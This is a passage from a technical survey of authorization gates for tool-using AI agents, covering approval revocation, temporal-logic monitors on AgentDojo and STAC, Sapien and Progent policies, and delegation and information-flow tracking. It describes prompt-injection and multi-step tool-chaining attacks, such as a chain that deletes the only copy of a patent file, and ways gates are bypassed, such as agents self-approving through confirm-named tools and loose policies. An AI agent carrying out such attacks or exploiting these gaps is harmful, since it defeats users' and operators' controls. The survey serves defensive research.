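A fixed expiry catches only some stale approvals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a credential may outlast its task or expire in the middle of a long one. Shorter limits mean more approval requests, and tired users then grant broad permissions that the system saves.

The person who gave an approval may also withdraw it. This adds one symbol, `revoke(o)`, which returns the machine for o to "not approved". But a model may not detect the withdrawal. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models on tasks in which an approval or a fact behind it changed while the agent was working. When the models received no notice, they mostly still carried out the action, even if a read-only tool would have revealed the change.

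Other approvals become invalid because what was approved has changed. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it relied on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten. To catch a rewritten script, the gate must store a version number or fingerprint with the approval and compare it with the current one. A fixed list of yes/no tests cannot do this.

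The gate must also keep each approval's details together, so that it can check whether a single approval is both live and for the current version. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and approval 4, which covers that version, is later revoked. A gate that separately tracks "some approval is live" and "some approval names the current version" would allow a change to version 8, although no live approval covers it.

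Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the action runs, as with the two agents that shared a spending cap. Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the check in the same indivisible step as the write. In a test with coding agents, a service that checked only whether its own data had changed published all twelve releases whose approval had been revoked. A service that also checked the approval published none of them, and the agents mostly switched to a test server they had separate permission to use.

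### Five general rules on recorded runs

Kekatos tested how far approval rules go on attacks that others had already recorded. The study uses five rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one kind of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or its configuration.

A program turned each run into a list of events. It identified calls, including approvals, by tool name, as in the payee experiments, and dropped their arguments. For example, one recorded attack consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two produce no event, and the others become an approval and a destructive action. No rule fires, because the approval comes before the destructive action.

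In that attack, the agent itself called `confirm_for_deletion`, and the monitor counted the call as an approval because its name contains "confirm". The written formula ties an approval to a particular action, but the replay accepted any earlier approval in the same run. After one approval, all five rules stopped reporting violations for the rest of the run, so a two-state automaton could have produced the same verdicts.

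An early version of the program searched for "ack", short for "acknowledge", and found it in `invite_user_to_slack`, so inviting someone to Slack counted as approval for everything that followed. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack environment from 40.3% to 63.9%.

### STAC and the results

*STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) was one of the two main collections of attacks. It contains 483 chains of two to six tool calls in which each call but the last looks harmless. In one example, the user asks the agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP file, then to delete the original, then to delete all ZIP files to save space, which destroys the only copy.

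A language model planned each chain, and another step ran the calls in a simulated environment and corrected those that failed. There were four larger environments, including banking and travel, and 62 simpler ones. When Li and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, the attacks succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average. The chain wasn't always necessary. In the four larger environments, asking only for the final step worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% with the chain.

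The five rules fired on the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. Most of the other chains ended in an action outside the five kinds the rules cover, such as a change to a calendar. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure the rules' false alarm rate. In the patent example, the rule on deletions would fire when the agent deletes the original, which is harmless while the ZIP file exists, and again when it deletes the ZIP file. To tell the two deletions apart, a policy would have to track how many copies of each document remain.

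On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, or 70.1%. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). The results vary widely between environments.

| Environment | Successful attacks flagged | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |

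The banking rates are higher here than for the blunt payment rule in the payee experiments because a run counts if any of the five rules fires. Ordinary banking tasks move money, so the rules flag nearly everything. In the travel environment, few actions of either sort match the five kinds.

Across the 22 undefended models in AgentDojo's release, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the benign firing rate from 16.7% to 34.8%. Both rates also depend on the keywords used to assign tools to kinds. On GPT-4o's runs, four such assignments gave detection rates between 69.0% and 79.9% and benign firing rates between 26.0% and 43.9%.

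The way detections are counted also favors the rules. A successful attack counts as flagged if a rule fires anywhere in the run, but the agent in an AgentDojo attack usually has a legitimate task too. If the user asked it to pay a bill, that payment can trigger a rule before the attacker's transfer does. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, but the user's own task may have triggered some of those early alarms too.

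### Why a richer language gained nothing

Kekatos attributes the poor precision to the recorded runs, almost none of which contains an approval. The rules therefore simply flag risky kinds of action, as the blunt payment rule did. A keyword filter with no memory would give the same verdicts on AgentDojo. First-order temporal logic can tie an approval to a particular file or make it expire after 24 hours, but that makes no difference in runs without approvals.

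AgentDojo couldn't have recorded approvals. Each run has exactly one user message, which states the task at the start, and the agent then works alone. The user never gets a turn to approve what the agent proposes, and none of the environments' 68 tools requests approval.

STAC has several user turns per run, so Kekatos searched the users' messages as well as the tool names. Tool names suggested an approval in 6 of 483 chains. A strict search for language that grants permission found it in 39 chains, but it came before the harmful step in only 3. For comparison, Kekatos ran the same search on 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, where the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes a record.

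| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns per run (mean) | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the risky action | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

All 1,039 approvals in τ-bench followed a turn in which the agent made no tool call, so they look like real answers to a proposal. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch. Kekatos suggests combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

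Adding more approvals to STAC would not make it a good test of these rules, because Li and colleagues assume that the attacker writes the user's messages, perhaps from a compromised account. If a gate asked the user to approve deleting the ZIP files, the request would go to the attacker. Approval protects against an injected instruction because the real user can refuse, but if the user is malicious, someone else has to give the approval.

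### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos proposes that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

- what happened: `timestamp`, `actor`, `tool`, `action`, `object` and `recipient`
- where it came from and who allowed it: `source`, `trust_domain`, `session_id` and `approval_id`
- what it changed: `state_before` and `state_after`.

Existing collections record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient. None of the three attack collections in the study has real timestamps, approval identifiers or a record of the state before and after each call. Adding these fields should take little work, because the benchmark software has the information when the agent calls a tool. The fields alone would not help AgentDojo, though, because `approval_id` would stay empty until the benchmark gave the user a chance to approve something.

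The list has no field for the amount, although Kekatos recommends binding an approval to the exact payee and amount. Unless `object` includes the amount, a monitor couldn't tell whether the agent had obtained approval for 50 dollars and then sent 5,000. Recording the call's full arguments would solve this.

### The same action at a different hour

Kekatos had to write short logs to test time limits, and ran MonPoly on them. The logs cover the consent rule, the six-hour limit on commands to a device, and a rule that requires an authorisation within the eight hours before the agent executes an action. Times are in hours from the start of each log.

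| Rule | Events | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent lasts 24 hours | consent at 0, export at 12 and 48, consent at 50, export at 60 | export at 48 |
| No third command within 6 hours | commands at 0, 2, 5, 30, 33 and 40 | command at 5 |
| Authorisation lasts 8 hours | authorisation at 0, execution at 6 and 40, authorisation at 44, execution at 48 | execution at 40 |

The exports at hours 12 and 48 are the same call on the same record after the same consent, and differ only in elapsed time. An automaton that reads the order of the calls but no ticks must give both the same verdict, unless it also forbids repeated exports. The window includes its end points, so an export exactly 24 hours after the consent would pass.

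Enforcing the limit on commands requires knowing more than the time since the last command. The commands at hours 5 and 33 each come three hours after the previous one, but only the command at hour 5 is the third within six hours. An event-recording automaton can't enforce this limit exactly, because its clock restarts at every command. An ordinary timed automaton can enforce it with two clocks that it resets in turn, so that one always shows the time since the command before last.

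Kekatos also generated 1,400 traces for these and similar rules, half of them violations, and MonPoly classified all of them correctly. The researchers wrote the traces to fit the rules, so this tests how the monitor handles time, not how well the rules protect against attacks.

Another hand-written log, for a smart building, combines several kinds of permission. One rule allows a temperature setting above 28 degrees only during maintenance, so that permission ends with an event instead of a deadline. Another rule allows a compressor to start only if a damper has opened in the last three hours. Of the 13 actions in the log that the rules cover, MonPoly flagged the six violations and passed the other seven. In one violation, the damper had opened first, as required, but four hours before the compressor started.

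## Sapien: a policy written for one task, with variables

A designer writes a payment or approval rule once, and the gate applies it to every run. This works well for an agent with a single job. But a general-purpose assistant may manage someone's mail, files and bank account, and which calls are acceptable depends on what the user has just asked for. The agent needs `send_money` to refund a friend, but if the user asked for a summary of the inbox, a call to `send_money` is almost certainly a theft or a mistake.

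*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) traces the problem to when a policy can be written. The developer of an ordinary app knows what it will do and can write its policy before anyone installs it, but nobody knows the right policy for an agent until the user gives it a task. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), by Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, therefore proposed that a language model write a new policy for each request and that ordinary code enforce it.

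*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Tsai and Bagdasarian also worked on, gives such policies a memory. For each task, the system, also called Sapien, has a language model write an automaton with variables. Some other gates, such as FORGE, can also decide on a call based on earlier ones, but people write the rules for those gates in advance.

### What a refund needs

One of the preprint's examples is the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". The agent needs two tools, `list_transactions` and `send_money`.

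The simplest policy is a list of these two tools. It stops the agent from sending email or deleting files, but an agent under an attacker's control could still send any amount of money to any account.

Fixed limits on the arguments don't solve this, because the right account and amount are in the transaction history, which the agent hasn't read when the model writes the policy. The model could guess a cap of 500 dollars, but the attacker could still receive up to that amount.

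As in the payee example, a rule about order doesn't solve the problem either. The expression `list_transactions . send_money`, where the dot means "then", blocks any payment before the lookup and any second payment, but the one permitted payment can go to any recipient.

The gate has to compare the payment with the result of the lookup. A Sapien policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then allow a payment only if its recipient and amount appear among last week's incoming transfers.

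The model still has to write this comparison carefully, because each test in a Sapien policy receives only one argument. Suppose one test accepts any recipient who sent money last week, and another accepts any amount that arrived last week. The gate would let the agent send Alice's 900 dollars to someone who had transferred one cent. To prevent this, both tests have to select the same transaction, such as the most recent one.

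### The language

A Sapien policy is a regular expression over tool calls. Its basic operators are sequence, choice (`read_inbox + read_calendar`) and repetition (`search_web*`). Finite automata can handle all three, as well as fixed argument values, since checking these requires only the current call.

Sapien also has an interleaving operator, called shuffle:

`(read_inbox . send_email) || (search_web . post_msg)`

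The agent may interleave the steps of the two subtasks freely, but it must still read the inbox before it sends the email. The result is a finite automaton with one state for each pair of positions in the two subtasks. The operator keeps the expression short, but the number of states multiplies with each added subtask, as with the ten theatres.

Variables let a policy express more than a finite automaton can. In `list_transactions@t`, the variable t stores the call's arguments and result for later tests. Sapien's language draws on *Regular expressions for data words*, in which Libkin, Tan and Vrgoč showed that regular expressions with a limited memory describe the same traces as register automata.

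Sapien's variables can hold more than a register. A variable inside a repetition collects a list with one entry per call. The lookup rule for payees could therefore take this form:

`(list_transactions@seen)+ . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(in_seen))*`

This allows one or more lookups, followed by any number of payments to accounts that the lookups returned. The list of returned accounts can grow without limit, so no fixed number of registers could replace it.

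Another construct leaves part of the policy blank until the agent has read something. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", nobody can know from the request which tools the agent will need. The model writes

`get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)`

Once the page arrives, the agent calls a special tool to fill the gap in the policy. The function `gen_todo` turns the page's text into an instruction, the policy-writing model writes a policy for that instruction, and Sapien inserts it. The automaton is always finite, but nobody can construct all of it before the run.

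Deferral also makes an exception to Sapien's main safeguard. The policy-writing model normally sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so injected text can't reach it. Tiffany and colleagues argue that a user who asks an agent to do the tasks on a page has delegated the decision to that page, as if its text were part of the request. That is reasonable for a list that only the user can edit, but if other people can edit the page, they can influence the policy.

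Finally, a test can ask a language model a yes/no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model receives only the texts it has to compare. An attacker may be able to cause a false "yes", but the other tests on tools, order and arguments still apply.

### What arbitrary Python gives up

Sapien's tests, which it calls predicates, are Python functions. The older languages for data words allow little more than checks for equality, so that a program can still answer some general questions about an expression. Sapien only needs to evaluate its predicates on actual calls, so the policy-writing model can use any Python code, for example to parse dates or compare amounts in different formats.

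The drawback is that no program can analyse every such policy in advance. Suppose a policy permits one call to `send_money`, with a predicate that takes the proposed amount n, runs some fixed program for n steps, and returns "true" if the program has stopped by then. The gate can evaluate this predicate for any amount. But the policy allows some payment if and only if the program eventually stops, and as with Ray's two-counter policies, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it does. This example uses no variables or repetition, so restricting the rest of the language wouldn't help.

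For the same reason, no checker can always tell whether one such policy is stricter than another. A predicate can also contain a loop that never ends, so the gate needs a time limit.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* calls for policy languages that people can analyse formally, and for methods that predict the right policy from a task. Sapien makes progress on the second, but its policies are harder to analyse formally. This matters less than it would for a company's standing rules, because a Sapien policy covers one task and nobody has to maintain it. Still, analysing the policy before the run could catch some of the model's mistakes.

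### Two inbox tasks at once

Suppose the user asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to answer a question from Bob. With the predicates left out, the policy is

`(search_emails@inv . forward_email) || (search_emails@bob . reply_email)`

One predicate on `forward_email` requires the message to be an Acme invoice from the search stored in `inv`. The predicates on `reply_email` similarly check the message against `bob`. The policy allows any search terms, because the agent might search for "Acme" or "invoice".

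When the agent makes its first search, the gate therefore can't tell which subtask the search belongs to. Sapien keeps both possibilities. It tracks a set of configurations, each of which pairs a state of the automaton with the current values of the variables. For each proposed call, it follows these steps:

1. In every configuration, look for a transition for that tool whose predicates hold with that configuration's values.
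2. If no configuration has one, block the call and tell the agent which test failed.
3. Otherwise, run the call. Move each matching configuration to its next state, store the result if the transition names a variable, and discard the configurations that didn't match.

In the table, L is the number of completed steps in the invoice subtask, and R is the number in the Bob subtask. The two searches are c1 and c2.

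| Call | Configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | L0 R0, nothing stored |
| c1: search for "Bob" | L1 R0 with inv = c1, or L0 R1 with bob = c1 |
| c2: search for "Acme" | L1 R1 with inv = c1 and bob = c2, or L1 R1 with inv = c2 and bob = c1 |
| forward message 9 | L2 R1 with inv = c2 and bob = c1 |
| reply to message 7 | L2 R2 with inv = c2 and bob = c1 |

After the second search, both configurations are in the same state and differ only in their values. An ordinary automaton would treat them as one. The second search returned message 9, the Acme invoice, so the forward is possible only if `inv` holds c2. Sapien discards the other configuration, and the reply must use a message from the first search. A gate that had immediately assigned the first search to the invoice subtask would have blocked a legitimate forward.

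The number of configurations can grow quickly. If k interleaved subtasks each start with the same unrestricted search, there are k! ways to assign the first k searches, or about 3.6 million for ten subtasks. If two subtasks may each search any number of times, every search doubles the number of configurations. An ordinary nondeterministic automaton never has to track more possibilities than it has states. This growth wasn't a problem on the benchmark tasks, where Tiffany and colleagues report that checks without a language model took less than a millisecond per step.

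This policy also has a dead end. It allows exactly two searches, so if the agent searches for "Acme" and the invoice doesn't come up, the agent can't search again and can never forward the invoice. Agent-C uses a solver to look for a compliant continuation before it allows a call, but Sapien only checks whether the call matches a transition from the current state. The model that writes the policy therefore has to allow repeated searches in case one fails.

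### Testing with a hijacked agent

Most AgentDojo tasks take no more than five turns, so Tiffany and colleagues also used Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 108 tasks across 32 applications with 604 tools. In one task, the agent has to collect homework from email attachments, run each program and enter grades in a course system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the original tests, needed about 20 turns per task and completed 38.6% of them.

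Toolathlon's instructions are deliberately vague, like those of real users, and the agent has to work out the details from the files and records it finds. The benchmark is a hard test for Sapien because the model that writes its policy can't see those files and records.

The tests used two of Google's models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash) and two of Anthropic's (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). In each run, the same model wrote the policy and acted as the agent. The baseline was a list of permitted tools that the model wrote for each task, in the style of *Contextual Agent Security*.

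All four models ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The researchers paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gave 949 attack instances. Toolathlon has no attacks, so they wrote one or two attacker goals for each task, 212 in total, using the task's own tools and data. For example, in a task that compiles interview feedback, the attacker wants to turn a rejected candidate into a strong hire. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran all of Toolathlon, but to save money, the other three ran only a random subset of 20 tasks with 40 attack instances.

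Most studies plant injections and count how often the agent obeys them, so the model's own resistance improves the gate's score. The Sapien study instead assumed that the attacker already controls the agent, and checked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal. It also assumed that language models always give the answer the attacker wants, and that any part of the policy filled in from text the attacker could influence allows everything. It treated only the initial policy and the parts filled in from text the attacker could not influence as trustworthy.

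No general method can answer this question for policies that contain arbitrary Python, so the study combined several methods. An attack counted as blocked if the policy ruled out a tool that the attack needs, and as successful if the policy allowed AgentDojo's reference attack. In other cases, a second agent looked for a sequence of calls that the policy would allow. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand, so some of the "blocked" verdicts depend on their judgement.

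The table gives the share of attack instances blocked.

| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon subset, tool list | Toolathlon subset, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien blocked 64.6% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and the tool list blocked 32.4%.

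Most AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a tool list stops more than four fifths of them. Sapien stops between half and two thirds of the rest. The tool list does much worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task requires. The differences between models on the Toolathlon subset are less certain, since the best and worst models differ by only nine attacks.

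These figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from memory. Sapien differs from the tool list in its variables, its rules about order and its fixed limits on arguments, and the study did not test a policy with only the fixed limits. A rule that email may go only to `alice@corp.com` needs no memory, and such rules could account for a large part of the gain.

### Task success and delay

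Sapien rarely prevented the agent from completing its task. On AgentDojo, each model completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy, and zero to two fewer with the tool list. On the Toolathlon subset, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. On the full set, the agent's success rate with Sapien was within 4% of its rate without a policy.

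On Toolathlon, the tool list did worse than Sapien. A tool list has to allow a tool completely or not at all, so the model often left out a sensitive tool that the task turned out to need. Sapien could allow the same tool with restrictions.

When Sapien caused a failure, the policy often relied on a false assumption about the data. One predicate required "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocked calls were followed by a permitted one. Those blocks were mostly on calls that make a change, such as updating a payment, and the agent had no other way to make it.

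Sapien's main drawback is the time it adds. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with the tool list and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo, tasks took an average of 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without a policy. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, about two thirds of the total time. On tasks with a deferred part, filling in that part took another 74 to 196 seconds.

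On long tasks, the policy also saved some time. Among the Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it needed 19.9% fewer model calls with Sapien. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that the policy, which the agent sees in its prompt, works as a plan.

### The attacks that remain

Most of the attacks that got past Sapien, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depend on what a text means. Usually the attacker wants the agent to write something false or harmful in a file or message that the task requires anyway. In other cases, the user has told the agent to follow instructions in a document that the attacker can edit. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker's goal is only to make the agent include a certain sentence in its answer. This involves no tool call, so no gate on tool calls can stop it, and it accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark.

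Loose policies caused another 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. Sapien's language could have expressed a tighter rule, but the model didn't write one. For instance, it restricted a file write to a folder instead of a single file, so the attacker could write to other files in that folder. In one AgentDojo policy, it got a parameter's name wrong, so the real parameter had no restriction. Comparing the policy with the tool's definition would have caught this error.

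The remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo used tools that only read. Sapien often leaves these tools unrestricted because the agent may need to explore. One attacker's goal is only to make the agent visit a web address. Tighter limits on reading would stop that attack but could also break tasks that require browsing.

These results also depend on narrow tools. A predicate can easily check the recipient of a payment, but it can't reliably determine what an arbitrary program will do, so the study removed Toolathlon's tool for running Python.

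### When the model writes the wrong policy

Keeping injected text away from the policy-writing model protects it from attackers, but the model can still make mistakes. Sapien has the model draft the policy and then correct it against a checklist, which includes, for example, checking that the policy allows the read-only tools the task needs.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) shows how such mistakes arise. It had a language model translate access policies into Rego, a language for authorization rules. When the model wrote the rules in a single attempt, 62.5% of the policies that should have denied an action were wrong. A typical error was to set the default to "deny" without adding a rule that forbids the action, so another rule could still allow it. The model also left out the condition in 60% of the policies that depend on ownership. Another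 typical error was a rule for "the assigned nurse" that gave access to every nurse. All of these rules can pass a syntax check.

A missing prohibition would do less harm in Sapien, which blocks every call that the expression doesn't describe. A missing condition is a bigger concern because it makes a permission too broad, as in the loose Toolathlon policies.

*Environment Steering* (2026) also uses a language model to write a policy for each task, guided by examples that the researchers corrected by hand. It acknowledges that some of its policies may be too strict and others too permissive.

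Verifying a gate in advance doesn't remove this dependence. *NOMOS* compiles written policies into gates that a program checks before use. In its AgentDojo tests, an injected calendar event still got through with both agent models, because the formal condition was weaker than the written clause it came from.

Even a correct translation can be too broad if the user's request is vague. If the user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, Sapien's policy allows a reply to either. An attacker could pose as the second Bob. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that Sapien could detect vague requests and ask the user to clarify before it writes a policy.

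### Progent: rewriting the rules instead

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles information that appears only during the run differently. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on the current call's arguments. It has no variables and can't constrain the order of calls, so each policy is a symbolic automaton with a single live state. After a tool call, a language model may rewrite the rules to include what the agent has learned. For the refund, it could add a rule that allows a payment to the account it found in the transaction history.

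The model therefore reads tool results while it writes rules, and these may contain injected text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such text could lead the update to relax the restrictions. Progent guards against this with the SMT solver Z3. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

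A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink.

In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of the inbox on Slack, so the model adds tools for reading mail and posting messages. Adding them requires approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model restricts posts to that name, which takes effect automatically. An injected instruction then asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model adds `send_email` in response, the solver detects that the policy has expanded, and the approver can refuse the change.

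The solver can make this comparison because Progent's conditions use a small set of operations, such as comparisons, membership in a list and text patterns. Sapien allows arbitrary Python, so no solver could always make the comparison.

However, a narrower policy isn't necessarily better. Suppose the first policy for the refund allows any payment, and injected text causes the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account. The new policy permits a subset of the calls the old one did, so the change takes effect without approval. If the first policy allows no payments, the update that adds the refund needs approval from someone who can recognise the right account. In Sapien, the model writes the test before the agent reads any account numbers, so text in the transaction history can't change it.

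On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy-writing model, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The experiment approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check contributed nothing to this figure. It shows only how well GPT-4o wrote rules under ordinary injection attacks. The first policy, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

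Shi and colleagues also tried different policy-writing models while keeping GPT-4o as the agent. Attack success stayed below 5% with all of them, but only the best reached 1%. The Sapien study changed the model in both roles together, so it can't separate a model's skill at writing policies from its skill as an agent.

Progent's 1.0% isn't comparable with Sapien's 5 to 7%. Progent's figure is the share of attacks that succeeded against a working GPT-4o agent, which ignored many injections even without a gate, while Sapien's is the share that its policy would allow if the attacker chose every call.

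## Data and permissions passed between agents

Sapien and Progent each guard a single agent, but larger jobs may involve several. For example, an agent writing a market report may hand the research to a second agent and the figures to a third, along with some of its own permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a preprint on delegation, limits each agent to the permissions that its delegator holds and its own role allows, so permissions cannot grow along the chain.

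### Returning permissions in reverse order

Suppose agents lend permissions and must later return them. If A lends to B, and B lends to C, C must return its permission before B does. In general, each return must match the most recent loan still outstanding. This is a safety property, because no later action can repair a return made in the wrong order.

With one kind of permission, the gate only has to count loans, as in the theatre example. With two kinds, `read` and `write`, counts aren't enough because the agents must return permissions in the reverse of the order they were lent. Lending `read` then `write` leaves the same counts as lending `write` then `read`, but the next return must be `write` in the first case and `read` in the second.

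No finite automaton can enforce the rule that agents return borrowed permissions in reverse order. With two kinds of permission, there are 2^n possible sequences of n loans. Returning the permissions of one sequence in reverse order is legal after that sequence but breaks the rule after any other sequence of n loans. The automaton therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2^n sequences, and n has no limit. A gate with a stack can enforce the rule by putting each loan on top, then checking and removing the top item at each return.

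A fixed limit on delegation depth makes the policy finite-state again. With two kinds of permission and at most d loans outstanding, the automaton needs 2^(d+1) − 1 live states, which is 15 for a depth of three and 2,047 for a depth of ten. Agent designs often limit delegation depth. *AgentCap* (2026) rejects delegations deeper than the applicable rule allows, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes delegation up to a fixed length among its basic types. If the gate must also track which agent holds each permission, and agents can have any name, it needs a register for each level.

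Where depth has no limit, a designer can use a visibly pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack in which each input symbol determines how the stack's height changes. *Model Checking Temporal Properties of Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2021) defines it so that a call adds an item, a return removes one, and any other symbol leaves the height unchanged. Two such automata that read the same trace always have stacks of equal height, so a single automaton can simulate both. A program can therefore decide whether one policy is stricter than another, which is impossible in general for ordinary pushdown automata.

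*SafeTree* (2025) uses these automata for microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. Its policies can constrain everything that happens inside a particular call, including further calls at any depth. It proves that monitors distributed across the services reach the same state as one central monitor.

However, delegation between agents doesn't always follow a stack. Two supervisors may give the same agent access to a database, and one may later withdraw it while the other does not. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that keeps access open while at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid. A gate that enforces this rule has to store the graph of delegations and search it for a valid path.

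Credentials can also carry some of this information. *AgentCap* checks a chain of signed tokens from the agent's own token back to the root, and rejects the chain if any step is invalid or revoked. But *Agent-ZTA* (2026) points out that an agent further up the chain may become less trustworthy while the credentials below it remain valid. To respond to that change, a gate also needs current information about the agents further up the chain.

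### A graph of influence

A guardrail may need to enforce the rule "nothing derived from this confidential file may leave the company". One agent may summarise the file, a second may shorten the summary, and a third may put a figure from it in an email. Such a chain can be any length. The log may also record unrelated work between these steps, so an email sent after a confidential read may contain nothing derived from the file.

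*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a gate that records which events may have influenced which others. Its graph has a node for each message, tool call and tool result, and an edge from each event to the later events that used it. When a language model writes a message, FORGE adds an edge to it from every message in the history the model received, because FORGE can't determine which of them the model used.

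Rule writers state policies for FORGE in Datalog, a database language made up of if-then rules. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The rule about the confidential file could read:

```
Secret(e) :- ConfidentialRead(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Secret(a).
```

The second rule is recursive because `Secret` appears on both sides, so it covers chains of any length. Without recursion, each length would need its own rule. The transitive closure of `DependsOn` links each event to everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, and the first two rules together compute part of it.

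A Datalog engine evaluates the policy by applying its rules until they produce no new facts. This process always ends, because a finite graph allows only finitely many facts of each kind. For a fixed policy, the running time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. FORGE also permits "not" in rules, as long as no predicate depends on its own negation. A `Deny` overrides an `Allow`.

### A small graph by hand

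Three agents work at the same time. The table lists their events in log order and leaves out the users' requests.

| Event | Agent | What happens | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | reads the confidential sales forecast | nothing |
| 2 | B | reads the public price list | nothing |
| 3 | A | sends a summary to C | 1 |
| 4 | B | proposes an email to a customer | 2 |
| 5 | C | shortens the summary and sends it to B | 3 |
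| 6 | B | proposes a second email to the customer | 2, 4, 5 |

The first rule yields `Secret(1)`. Because event 3 depends on event 1, the second rule then yields `Secret(3)`, and after that `Secret(5)` and `Secret(6)`. No rule yields `Secret(2)` or `Secret(4)`, so FORGE allows the first email and blocks the second.

An automaton that reads only the kinds of call can't make this distinction, since both emails come after a confidential read.

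### How much of the graph the gate needs

For this rule, the gate can use taint marks instead of keeping the graph or using recursion. A taint mark is one bit that records whether an event derives from confidential data. The gate marks a new event "yes" if it is a confidential read or depends on any event marked "yes". The new mark is correct because the marks it relies on are already correct, and it never needs updating because an event's dependencies don't change afterwards.

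This is per-key state, as in the table of payees, except that each new entry is computed from existing ones. A finite automaton is enough if the list of agents is fixed and agents share data only through messages. Its symbols identify the sender and receiver of each message, and it stores one bit per agent, which gives eight states for A, B and C. For a single agent that keeps its full history, two states are enough, as in Schneider's example.

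Palumbo and colleagues give a related policy as an example of one that requires recursion. The policy blocks any external email influenced by both untrusted input and sensitive data. But putting two taint marks on each event, one for untrusted input and one for sensitive data, gives the same verdicts.

Marks can also make a policy easier to analyse. *Tether* (2026) treats secrecy labels as part of the gate's state and uses the proof assistant Lean to check whether secret data can reach the agent's context. It either proves that this can't happen or searches for a sequence of steps that would cause it. In contrast, no program can decide in general whether two recursive Datalog policies are equivalent.

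Marks fail when data is reclassified after they are set. Suppose the company classifies the forecast as confidential only after event 5. Every mark is already "no", so the gate would let the second email out. With the graph, the gate can apply the new classification to event 1 and find everything derived from it. Marks would also allow this if each one listed all the source files behind an event, but they would then have no fixed size.

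In FORGE's test with a coding agent, one rule lets the agent push code to a shared repository only if every recent edit is covered by a passing security scan, meaning that the scan depends on the edit. This rule needs more than a fixed mark for a different reason. For one agent with a full history, it again takes two states, because a scan covers all earlier edits. But when several agents edit in parallel, a scan covers only the edits that reached the agent running it.

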